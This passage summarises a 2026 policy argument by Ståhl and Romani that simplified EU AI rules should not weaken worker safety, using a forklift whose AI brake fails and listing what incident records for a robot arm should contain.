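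In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers must wait until 2028 for the machinery rules, and argue that standards can't create protections missing from the law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. For a robot arm, such a record would need to include the camera images, the model's confidence and the threshold applied to it, the versions of the policy and the calibration, and the response that followed.
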